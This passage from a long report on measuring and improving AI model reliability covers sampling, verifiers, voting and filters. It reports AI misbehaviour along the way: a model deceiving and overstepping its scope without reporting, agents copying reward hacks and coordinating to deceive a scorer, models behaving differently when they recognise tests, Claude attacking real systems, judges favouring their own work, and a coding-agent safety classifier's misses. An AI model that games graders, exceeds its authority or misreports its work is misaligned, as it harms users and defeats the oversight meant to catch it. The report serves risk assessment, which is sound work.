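Which of two models fails on fewer requests can depend on how many answers are sampled per request, even if both measurements are accurate. Suppose model A always fails on 1% of requests and never on the others, while model B has a 0.1% chance of failing each time it answers any request. With one answer per request, A fails on 1% of requests and B on about 0.1%. With 10,000 answers per request, A still fails on 1%, but B fails at least once on nearly all of them.

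The better choice depends on who is asking. When customers each ask once, the average query risk determines the chance of at least one failure, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. B's average is a tenth of A's, so B is safer for these customers. But someone who wants a harmful answer to a particular request can ask repeatedly. B will eventually give a harmful answer to any request, whereas A will never give one to 99 requests in 100.

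Rankings also depend on how the tester detects failures. AISI used another language model to look for cheating and treats its rates as lower bounds, because that model may have missed some. If the detector misses the same share of every model's failures, the order stays the same. But suppose A cheats in 10% of runs and the detector catches 90% of them, while B cheats in 14%, in ways that are harder to detect, and the detector catches half. A then appears to cheat in 9% of runs and B in 7%. The US standards agency, NIST, similarly cautions that its cheating figures show what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. Asking the models doesn't solve the problem, because those that AISI tested didn't always report their cheating.

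### A test after repairs, and models that recognise tests

Developers usually fix the failures that a test reveals, but a clean retest on the same requests proves little, as the previous section explained. The risk that remains after these fixes depends on how many kinds of failure the model has.

Suppose a model has 1,000 kinds of failure, each of which occurs once in 100,000 requests, so the total failure rate is 1%. A test of 1,000 requests reveals about ten failures, nearly all of different kinds. If the developer completely fixes those ten kinds, the model passes when given the same requests again, but its failure rate has only fallen to 0.99%. If the model had just two kinds of failure, each with a rate of 0.5%, the same test would find about five of each, and fixing both kinds would eliminate all the failures.

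The statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, found a way to tell these cases apart:

$$\text{rate of kinds not yet seen} \approx \frac{\text{number of kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{number of requests tested}}$$

In the first case this gives 10/1,000, or 1%, and in the second it usually gives zero. So a buyer should ask the developer how many failures of each kind the test found, and not only whether they were fixed. The estimate depends on how the failures are sorted into kinds, and it assumes that the fixes cause no new failures.

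Even new requests can make a model's failure rate look too low if the model recognises that they are part of a test. Models sometimes recognise tests, and researchers have seen some behave better when they do. If a model recognises 90% of test requests and never fails on those, its true failure rate is ten times the measured one. More runs won't correct this, because every run has the same bias. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that some harmful behaviour may appear only in contexts that are hard to find.

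Employers have a similar problem with staff who behave better during probation than afterwards. But a model that believes it is in a test could also be less careful. In the four incidents Anthropic studied, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude may have attacked real systems partly because it took them for simulated ones.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

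In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It also went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions. Kanchwala (2026) adds in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other whether it reported what it had done.

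Exceeding authority and failing to report it are worse together than separately, because an agent that reports its overreach gives someone a chance to undo the damage. If the two faults were independent and each became twice as common, unreported overreach would become four times as common.

In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) writes that the model was expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help. A buyer who compared only average performance might well have preferred the rejected model despite its safety problems. The case also shows an advantage of selecting models over hiring people, since one decision by OpenAI kept the model's faults away from every customer.

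About seven weeks later, on November 17, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the next models. If the company used the same evaluations to fix the problems and to approve the new models, passing them is weaker evidence than it would have been the first time. The 0.8% cheating rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is more informative because it comes from an outside company's private scenarios.

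### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A buyer who can't run tests this large may have to rely on the developer's own assessment. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed one such assessment in October 2026. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from models acting on aims their developer didn't intend (misalignment). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

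They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards and training. Evidence that a model is safe because it can't carry out a complicated attack goes out of date quickly, since a more capable successor needs a new argument. Reliable refusals give somewhat more reason to expect that a successor trained in the same way will also refuse.

The reviewers also weren't confident that the methods behind the report would have detected a higher risk. Finding no problem is reassuring only if the search would probably have found one that existed. Under the adjusted rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate is 80 times higher if a test detects 1% of failures than if it detects 80%, so the bound could be off by that much if nobody knows which is true.

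The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November, with access to much more private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low but disputed how much safety margin remained, because it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own threshold for an early warning.

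### Failures that several models share

A company that doesn't trust any single model could give each request to two models and have a person review any disagreement. How much this helps depends on how often the models fail on the same request, and on whether they then give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the second question in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and one with 349. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

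When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard and 42% on the larger one. If each had picked a wrong answer at random, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no announced link between them. Choosing a second model from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors.

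Some of this agreement may come from the questions rather than the models. If the answer key is wrong, two accurate models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so people would probably agree more often than chance too. The questions came from an examination-style test, and the results don't show how often models share rare, severe failures. But models also seem to share errors on other kinds of task. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. The models' departures from human ratings were strongly correlated, at about 0.65 for typical pairs from different companies, though errors in the human ratings could account for some of this.

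Here is what shared failures do to a two-model check. Suppose each model fails on 1% of requests. The check misses a failure when both models fail and give the same wrong answer:

| | Independent failures | Shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Second model fails when the first does | 1% | 30% |
| Both then give the same wrong answer | 33% | 60% |
| Requests with an undetected failure | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 560 |

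Even when the models share failures, the check reduces undetected failures from one in 100 to one in 560, but someone who assumed the models fail independently would expect a result more than 50 times better. The 30% is only an assumption, and a company can measure its own figure by giving the second model only the requests on which the first failed. If the first model failed 47 times and the second failed on 14 of those requests, the overlap is about 30%, give or take 13 percentage points.

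Shared errors can also distort the choice of model. A model that judges other models' answers tends to accept mistakes it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated models that were more accurate. A company that uses a model to rank candidates should therefore check by hand a sample of the judge's verdicts on each candidate.

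Organisations that use similar models can all make the same mistake about the same person. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. The models should agree to some extent because some applicants are weak, but when the models all wrongly reject someone, that person can't avoid the mistake by applying elsewhere.

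Agents that see each other's work can also pick up failures they would rarely have alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was marked as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

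Tests of isolated agents can greatly underestimate how often agents cheat when they share records. Faisal reports a case outside experiments in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive an automatic scorer. A company that plans to run agents in teams should test them in teams and remove rejected cheats from the shared record instead of only labelling them.

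## Generating several answers and choosing one

After choosing a model, a company can send it the same request several times, then combine the answers or keep one. How much this helps depends on whether bad answers recur from run to run and whether anyone can tell them from good ones.

### Majority voting

In majority voting, the software generates several answers and returns the most common one. Suppose each run is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all the wrong runs give the same wrong answer. With five runs, the vote is right if at least three of them are:

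$$P(\text{vote is right}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

If each run has a 90% chance of being right, a majority vote of five independent runs has a 99.1% chance. If each run has a 40% chance, the vote has only a 31.7% chance, and with 51 runs this falls to about 7%. Voting removes the variation between runs and leaves the answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, the error is bias, and adding runs makes the vote more likely to select it.

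More votes can therefore lower a company's overall accuracy. If a single run is right 90% of the time on half of the company's tasks and 40% of the time on the other half, overall accuracy is 65% with one run, 66.2% with three, 65.4% with five, and about 54% with 51. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) lists this among the known weaknesses of voting, along with its poor fit for questions that have very many possible answers or no fixed set of answers. For example, two good reports on the same topic never match word for word, so there are no identical answers to count.

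Voting works much better when the wrong answers differ. If each run is right 40% of the time and no two wrong runs agree, two votes out of five are enough for the right answer to win, and it wins about 71% of the time with ties broken at random.

The same reasoning applies to rare failures. In the previous section, model A failed every time on the same 1% of requests, while model B had a 0.1% chance of failing on any request. A majority vote among three runs leaves A's failure rate at 1% but cuts B's to about three in a million. Most real models are probably somewhere in between. If a tenth of a model's failures recur on every run, voting can't cut its failure rate by more than a factor of ten.

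### Averages and medians

When the answers are numbers, the software can average them instead. If b is the bias and σ² is the run-to-run variance, the average of n independent runs has

$$\text{mean squared error} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With a bias of 2 and a variance of 9, the mean squared error is 13 for one run and 5 for the average of nine runs. Averaging more runs never brings it below 4, the square of the bias. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several of a model's answers reduced the variance but not the bias.

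Averaging protects poorly against outliers. Suppose one run in 100 is off by about 200 percentage points, like the 213% estimate in the finance study, and the others are nearly right. An average of five runs has a 4.9% chance of including an outlier, which then shifts the result by 40 points. Averaging therefore makes large errors five times smaller but almost five times as common. The median of five runs is far off only if at least three of them are outliers, which happens about once in 100,000 times. The median is clearly better for rare, independent errors, but neither method helps if every run uses the same biased method.

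### Best-of-n with a perfect verifier

In best-of-n selection, the software generates up to n answers and a verifier chooses between them. A verifier is a program, model or person that judges whether an answer is acceptable. Some verifiers accept or reject each answer, and the software keeps generating until one passes. Others score each answer, and the software returns the highest-scoring one.

With a perfect verifier, only one of the n answers has to be right, so the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that is right 40% of the time succeeds 92% of the time with five attempts, whereas voting would lower its success rate to 31.7%. The gain could be large in practice too. With such a verifier, a company could get a correct answer to every business task that Kimi-K3 solved at least once in 20 runs, not just to the much smaller share that it solved every time.

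### What an imperfect verifier does

Most verifiers make mistakes. Suppose a share p of the model's answers to a request is good, and the verifier accepts good answers at rate t and bad ones at rate f. On each draw, the software accepts a good answer with probability pt and a bad one with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise it rejects the answer, with probability r, and draws again. It may accept a good answer on the first draw, after one rejection, after two, and so on, so

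$$P(\text{accepted answer is good}) = pt\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{pt}{1-r} = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

More draws make it more likely that some answer passes the verifier, but they don't make a passing answer more likely to be good. Passing multiplies the odds that an answer is good by t/f, regardless of the number of draws.

Stroebl and colleagues give figures for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a set of short programming tasks. The verifier is a set of unit tests, which run each program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. The tests accept every good program and 25% of bad ones.

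| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Share of programs that are good | 87% | 13% |
| Chance of accepting a good program on one draw | 87% | 13% |
| Chance of accepting a bad program on one draw | 3% | 22% |
| Accepted programs that are good | 96% | 37% |

On the hard task, an accepted program is more likely to be bad than good, even with unlimited attempts.

In their data, 58% of tasks were easy and 42% hard. The formula then gives the following results per 100 tasks. The last two columns count each good program as +1 and each accepted bad program as −1 or −2.

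| Draws allowed | Good | Bad but accepted | None accepted | Net value, bad = −1 | Net value, bad = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9 | 11.0 | 33.1 | 44.9 | 33.9 |
| 2 | 64.4 | 17.2 | 18.4 | 47.2 | 30.1 |
| 3 | 67.2 | 21.1 | 11.7 | 46.1 | 25.1 |
| 5 | 69.8 | 25.3 | 5.0 | 44.5 | 19.2 |
| Unlimited | 71.6 | 28.4 | 0 | 43.2 | 14.9 |

Going from one draw to unlimited draws adds about 16 good programs and 17 bad ones. If a bad program costs as much as a good one is worth, two draws are best. If it costs twice as much, one draw is best. If it costs more than about five times as much, the company shouldn't use the model for this work.

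Bad programs accumulate because the easy tasks finish early. One rejection raises the chance that a task is hard from 42% to 83%. Of the programs accepted on the first draw, 84% are good, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third. A company that uses this method should therefore record how many attempts each answer took and check answers from later attempts more carefully.

### The experiments on resampling

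Stroebl and colleagues tested this on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Both have a small original set of unit tests and a much larger hidden set. For each model, the researchers generated at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. They used the original tests as the verifier, then ran the accepted programs on the hidden tests.

Weaker models' accepted programs failed the hidden tests more often. For some models, even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model at the time. This happens whenever the stronger model's success rate on one attempt is higher than the share of the weaker model's accepted programs that are correct. When the researchers set the penalty for an incorrect program at four times the reward for a correct one, five or fewer attempts were best for all four Llama and Code Llama models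 in that test.

The limit was tighter for some models than others. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of bad programs rose steeply with more attempts. For the Code Llama models it rose slowly, and many attempts could be worthwhile when bugs did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. Much of the problem came from some tasks with poor tests. One task asked for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list, and one model's program also dropped their decimals. The program passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

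These models are now old, and current ones would solve far more of such short tasks on the first attempt. The formula still applies. With the same tests, 86% of accepted programs would be good if the share of good programs on the hard tasks rose from 13% to 60%. But companies also give better models harder work, and many accepted answers will still be bad wherever good answers are scarce and the check is weak.

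### How the highest score can pick out the outliers

When a verifier scores answers, a very high score can mean that the answer is unusually good or that the verifier has made an unusually large mistake. Generating more answers makes such a mistake more likely.

Suppose the quality of most answers is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the verifier scores these answers exactly right. One answer in 1,000 instead gets a very high score regardless of its quality. The table compares the case where these overrated answers are of ordinary quality with the case where they are disasters with an average quality of −20, like those in the first section. An agent that deletes a database and then reports that everything went perfectly might fool a verifier this way.

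| Answers generated | Chance of returning an overrated answer | Average quality if overrated answers are ordinary | Average quality if they are disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 | −11 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 0.0 | −20 |

The case in the second row is the most dangerous for a buyer. Generating ten answers and choosing one makes disasters ten times as common as generating a single answer. But it also gives much better average quality, so a test of a few hundred requests would probably favor the method.

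Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed when this begins to happen. (They are not the group behind the finance study.) They compare the answer that best-of-n returns with what an ideal way of choosing would return. Leaving out constant factors, they prove that the shortfall in true quality is at most

$$\frac{A}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

A is larger when the model seldom writes excellent answers, and ε is the verifier's typical (root-mean-square) error on the model's ordinary output. The first term shrinks as n grows, because more attempts are more likely to include an excellent answer. The second term grows, because more attempts are also more likely to include rare answers, on which the verifier's error can be much larger than usual. If ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the verifier can overrate by a full point an answer that appears once in 100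 runs without raising its typical error above 0.1, since 1/100 × 1² = 0.1². A verifier that looks accurate on a random sample can therefore be completely wrong about the answers that best-of-100 returns.

The best n is roughly proportional to (A/ε)^(2/3), so cutting the verifier's error to an eighth makes the best n about four times as large. A company will rarely know A or ε for a given request, and Huang and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to tell where the decline begins. In their experiment on elementary maths problems, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the score of the chosen answers kept rising. The company therefore can't detect the decline from the score, and has to check a sample of the chosen answers by other means.

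Huang and colleagues also propose a replacement called inference-time pessimism. It draws answers at random, ignores those below a cut-off score, and returns higher-scoring ones more often, but it limits how far any answer's probability can rise. Someone has to choose that limit. Suppose it is a factor of ten, and an overrated answer appears once in 10,000 draws. The new method would return that answer at most once in 1,000 uses, while best-of-10,000 would return it 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that the method's guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows, and accuracy held up in their experiments. They also found that ordinary best-of-n can do about as well when good answers are reasonably common and n is well chosen.

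### When the verifier's errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens when selection becomes extreme. They write the score U as true quality V plus an error X that is independent of V, and ask for the average quality of answers that score above a threshold:

$$E[V \mid V + X \ge t] \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

When an answer's score is the sum of its quality and an independent error, the effect of selecting high scores depends on the tail of the error. If quality and error are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1, quality accounts for half of the score on average, so answers that score 6 have an average quality of 3, and raising the threshold keeps improving quality. But if the error has a heavy tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, nearly every extreme score comes from an extreme error. As the threshold rises,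 the average quality of the selected answers then falls back to that of answers chosen at random. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

Most of Kwa and colleagues' paper is about training. Developers often train a model to get high scores while penalising it for moving far from its original behaviour. The paper shows that this penalty may not help when scoring errors are heavy-tailed, because the model can get a very high average score from rare, enormously overrated answers while otherwise hardly changing.

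Kwa and colleagues also checked whether real verifiers' scores had heavy tails. They looked at the scores that a small and a medium-sized model gave to 30,000 random strings of tokens, and that the medium-sized model gave to 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores for the written texts looked roughly normal, but one set of scores for random strings was ambiguous. They also searched deliberately for texts with inflated scores and found only small gains. These results are mildly reassuring, but a sample of 16,000 texts has a 73% chance of containing no example of a kind of overrated answer that appears once in 50,000. Kwa and colleagues also think their assumption of independent errors is probably false in practice.

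Huang and colleagues later analyzed best-of-n with scores and quality both limited to a fixed range, so the errors can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense. Best-of-n can still get worse as n grows, because their analysis lets errors depend on the answer in any way. Capping the score therefore isn't enough to make best-of-n safe.

### Models as judges

For most office work, no program can check an answer, so companies often use another language model, or the same one, as the verifier. RAND, a research organisation, says existing methods of this kind are biased and easily thrown off, and that they often disagree with experts, especially in specialised scientific or safety-critical fields.

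A weak judge improves the results only slightly. If 90% of answers are good, and the judge accepts all the good ones but rejects only one bad answer in five, like the judge of transaction agents described earlier, about 92% of the accepted answers are good.

Models used as judges may also favour their own work. Researchers have found that they can be more likely to pass a faulty answer when they or a related model wrote it, even when a program could check the criteria. A company that asked a model to choose between the model's draft and an employee's could end up with the worse one, and the model might justify the choice confidently.

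A strong model that prefers its own answers when judging isn't necessarily biased, since they may really be the best. A company can check by giving the judge pairs of answers that people have already rated, some including the judge's own work and some not. If the judge wrongly prefers its own bad answers much more often than equally bad answers by another model, it is biased. If it makes both mistakes equally often, it may just be a poor judge. The company should show each pair in both orders, in case the judge favours whichever answer comes first.

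When all the candidates come from one model, a judge's preference for that model's work can't favour one candidate over another. Shared misunderstandings are the larger danger. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, with one attempt each and no human help. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of runs could not return an answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If the model made this mistake in every attempt at the task, voting would confirm it, and a judge with the same misunderstanding would accept it. Using a different model as the judge helps only as far as its errors differ, and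 the previous section showed that they often don't.

Selection also can't produce an answer that the model never gives. The two best models in Epoch's October tests met 65% of the requirements on average, and Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work if an employee had submitted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met Epoch's standard for employees either. When p is zero, the formula gives zero for any verifier that ever accepts a bad answer, and somebody still has to redo the best of 100 drafts.

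Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained against imperfect verifiers may also learn to exploit the verifiers' weaknesses. In his review *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls GPT-6.2 Astra "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user wants. This is one commentator's impression and not a measurement, but if he is right, a better model could have a higher f. In the hard programming task, raising f from 25% to 50% would reduce the share of accepted programs that are good from 37% to 23%.

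### Tasks with and without a reliable check

The value of extra attempts depends mostly on the check.

| Check | How a bad answer gets through | What more attempts do |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement doesn't say what the user meant | Make a valid proof more likely |
| Unit tests | No test covers the faulty case | Help on easy tasks, then mostly add bad answers |
| Model as judge | The judge shares the mistake or likes the style | Often help at first and then do harm |
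| Voting only | Most runs make the same mistake | Make the most common answer more certain to win |

A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a formal mathematical proof. It accepts no invalid proofs, so f is zero and the formula gives 100% for any model that ever finds a valid proof. Even a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is useful, since 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of including a valid proof. If the checker wrongly rejects some valid proofs, the model only needs more attempts. A person still has to check that the theorem is stated as intended, because the checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

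A small addition can make unit tests much more reliable. For example, one test with a decimal number would have caught the program that cut decimals off. In the hard task, reducing f from 25% to 2.5% would raise the share of accepted programs that are good from 37% to 86%, which no number of extra attempts could do. A company that can afford either more attempts or better tests should usually choose better tests. Test writers should be able to imagine the failures that matter most, since a test suite may check that a program's output is right without checking whether the program changes other files.

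The only check on a strategy memo or a medical recommendation is often someone's judgment. A majority vote won't restore a medical test that most runs omitted. Combining different models can help. In the NOHARM benchmark, teams of models gave less harmful advice than single models. Having agents review each other's work is less dependable, since peer review barely narrowed the spread among Gao and Xiao's 150 agents.

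### Tasks that allow only one attempt

All of these methods assume that the unused answers do no harm, which is true of drafts, calculations and programs that nobody has run yet. But an agent that sends emails, makes payments, deletes records, places trades or talks to a customer has already changed something on its first attempt. If each run on a live database has a 0.1% chance of wrongly deleting records, the chance that at least one of five runs does so is about 0.5%, and choosing the best run afterwards doesn't restore the records.

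For some of these tasks, a company can choose among several results before acting on any of them. It can generate five versions of an email and send one, or run an agent five times on copies of a database and pick the best result. It should then apply the changes from the chosen run directly, because running the agent again on the live database would be a sixth attempt with its own chance of failure.

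An agent can also use voting to choose each step. In the earlier example, a run with 20 forks, each with a 0.5% chance of a wrong turn, had a 9.5% chance of going wrong somewhere. If the software generates three proposals at every fork and takes the most common one, the chance falls to about 0.15%, provided the wrong turns are independent and the right action is the same each time. Voting can't correct a wrong turn that the model takes every time, and it roughly triples the computation needed for those steps.

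Other tasks can't be split because the world responds to what the agent does. In a negotiation, the other side reacts to the first offer, and a copy of the company's database can't reproduce a customer's reactions. The company can use a simulated customer to compare ways of handling the conversation, but the real customer may say something that didn't come up in any simulated run, and the agent then has only one chance to answer.

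## Holding back bad outputs before they take effect

When a task allows only one attempt, a company can't replace a bad result afterwards, but it can still stop the result before it takes effect. Software can hold an email, a payment or a database command until a program or a person has screened it. The model can also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. And the company can limit what an agent can do, so that any failures that get through do less damage.

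### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agent produces a million outputs, of which 100 are bad, and a filter catches 99% of the bad outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones.

| | Bad outputs | Good outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Let through | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |

Only one bad output gets through, but just 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are real. With θ again as the failure rate, s as the share of failures caught and f as the share of good outputs wrongly flagged,

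$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{s\theta}{s\theta + f(1-\theta)}$$

The same filter looks far better when failures are common. If 10% of outputs were bad, 92% of its alarms would be real. In a demonstration with equal numbers of good and bad outputs, 99% would be. A buyer should therefore ask the supplier for s and f and repeat the calculation with the failure rate in the buyer's own use.

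If the software discards everything it flags, the company loses 1% of its good outputs. That may not matter for marketing emails, but it would for insurance claims. If people instead spend three minutes reviewing each flagged output, they need about 505 hours, compared with 50,000 hours to review all million outputs.

### Where to set the threshold

Most filters give each output a score and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad outputs but also flags more good ones. The table shows four settings of the filter above, assuming that the scores of good and bad outputs each follow a bell curve and that reviewers recognise every bad output that reaches them.

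| Good outputs flagged | Bad outputs stopped, of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are real | Hours of review | Extra hours per extra bad output stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 82 | 100 | 45% | 9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 94 | 1,000 | 9% | 55 | 4 |
| 1% | 99 | 10,000 | 1% | 505 | 92 |
| 10% | 99.96 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 5,000 | 4,700 |

The last column matters most for the decision. If a bad output takes 50 hours to repair, the company should choose the second setting, because stopping each further failure would take 92 hours of review. If a bad output takes 1,000 hours to repair, the company should choose the third.

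In *Counting the Bandages*, looking up a figure in a financial brief takes three minutes, and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking all nine figures takes 27 minutes, so it saves time on average when the error rate is above 27/600, or 4.5%. An AI reviewer given the true error rate checked more as the rate rose, but it didn't follow this rule.

A company can also cut false alarms by screening fewer outputs. If 900,000 of the million outputs only read files and can't do harm, skipping them removes nine in ten false alarms without missing any harmful outputs.

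### A filter on a coding agent's actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter of this kind for the company's coding agent. Fixed rules let the agent read files and edit those in its own project, where people can undo changes. A language-model classifier screens riskier actions in two stages. The first stage is quick and errs towards blocking, and the second reasons about the actions the first flags.

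Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions and misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. Both stages together wrongly flagged 0.4% and missed 17%. In a million actions with 100 bad ones, adding the second stage would cut false alarms from about 85,000 to 4,000 and raise missed bad actions from about 7 to 17. With only 52 dangerous actions tested, the true miss rate for both stages together could plausibly be from 8% to 30%.

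False alarms do little harm here because the software returns them to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. The software calls in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

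Vague requests can make such a filter much worse. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test with 128 scenarios that varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. The system missed 115 of 142 risky actions (81%). Based on the reported rates, about 51 of those never reached the classifier because the fixed rules had already let them through. This is a second-hand report of deliberately difficult cases, so 81% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

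### Declining to answer when uncertain

When a model is answering questions rather than taking actions, the software can withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the system computes a risk score for each answer and releases the answer only if the score is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of released answers that are wrong.

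One possible score is the model's stated confidence. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. Calibration isn't enough, because a model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. They also found that models had generally become better at separating their successes from their failures on customer-service tasks but not on research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse.

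How well a system's confidence picks out its errors affects how much work people have to do. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patients' records, using a rule to decide which answers a clinician should review. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. But to meet a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, probably because Sonnet 5's confidence was better at picking out its errors.

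Another score comes from asking the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, a simple version of their measure is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Semantic entropy is zero when all ten of a model's answers to a question mean the same thing and 0.69 when they split evenly between two meanings. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, wrong answers had higher semantic entropy than right ones 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that the method detects arbitrary errors, which change from run to run, but doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong.

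### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this weakness in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all meant the same as the model's wrong greedy answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy ranked other errors above right answers 82% to 92% of the time. For self-consistent errors, the figure was 36% to 54%, which is about chance or worse. These errors have an entropy of about zero, like the model's most certain answers, so the measure can't do better.

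Errors that a model repeats in every sample limit how far withholding answers can lower its error rate. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. On 800 its samples all agree on the right answer, on 50 they all agree on a wrong one, and on 150 they disagree. Withholding the 150 leaves 850 answers, of which 5.9% are wrong, and a stricter agreement threshold can't lower that. Phillips and colleagues found such a limit in a small model answering biomedical questions. Filtering its answers with entropy-based scores couldn't bring the error rate down to 15% and still leave a useful share of questions answered.

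Tan and colleagues found that larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Checking whether answers agree can't detect self-consistent errors, so these may make up a larger share of the remaining errors as models improve. The study tested open models from 2024 on questions with short factual answers.

Phillips and colleagues trained a small program to predict from a model's internal numbers whether its answer was right. Combining this prediction with entropy usually worked better than using entropy alone. Tan and colleagues got further improvement by using a second model's internal numbers. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. That is much less overlap than Kim and colleagues found in multiple-choice tests, but open questions allow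 many more wrong answers, and this measure counts only errors that the second model also repeats.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal methods choose the threshold so that the error rate comes with a mathematical guarantee. The company takes n requests with known answers and counts W(τ), the number of wrong answers the system would release at threshold τ. It then picks the loosest threshold for which

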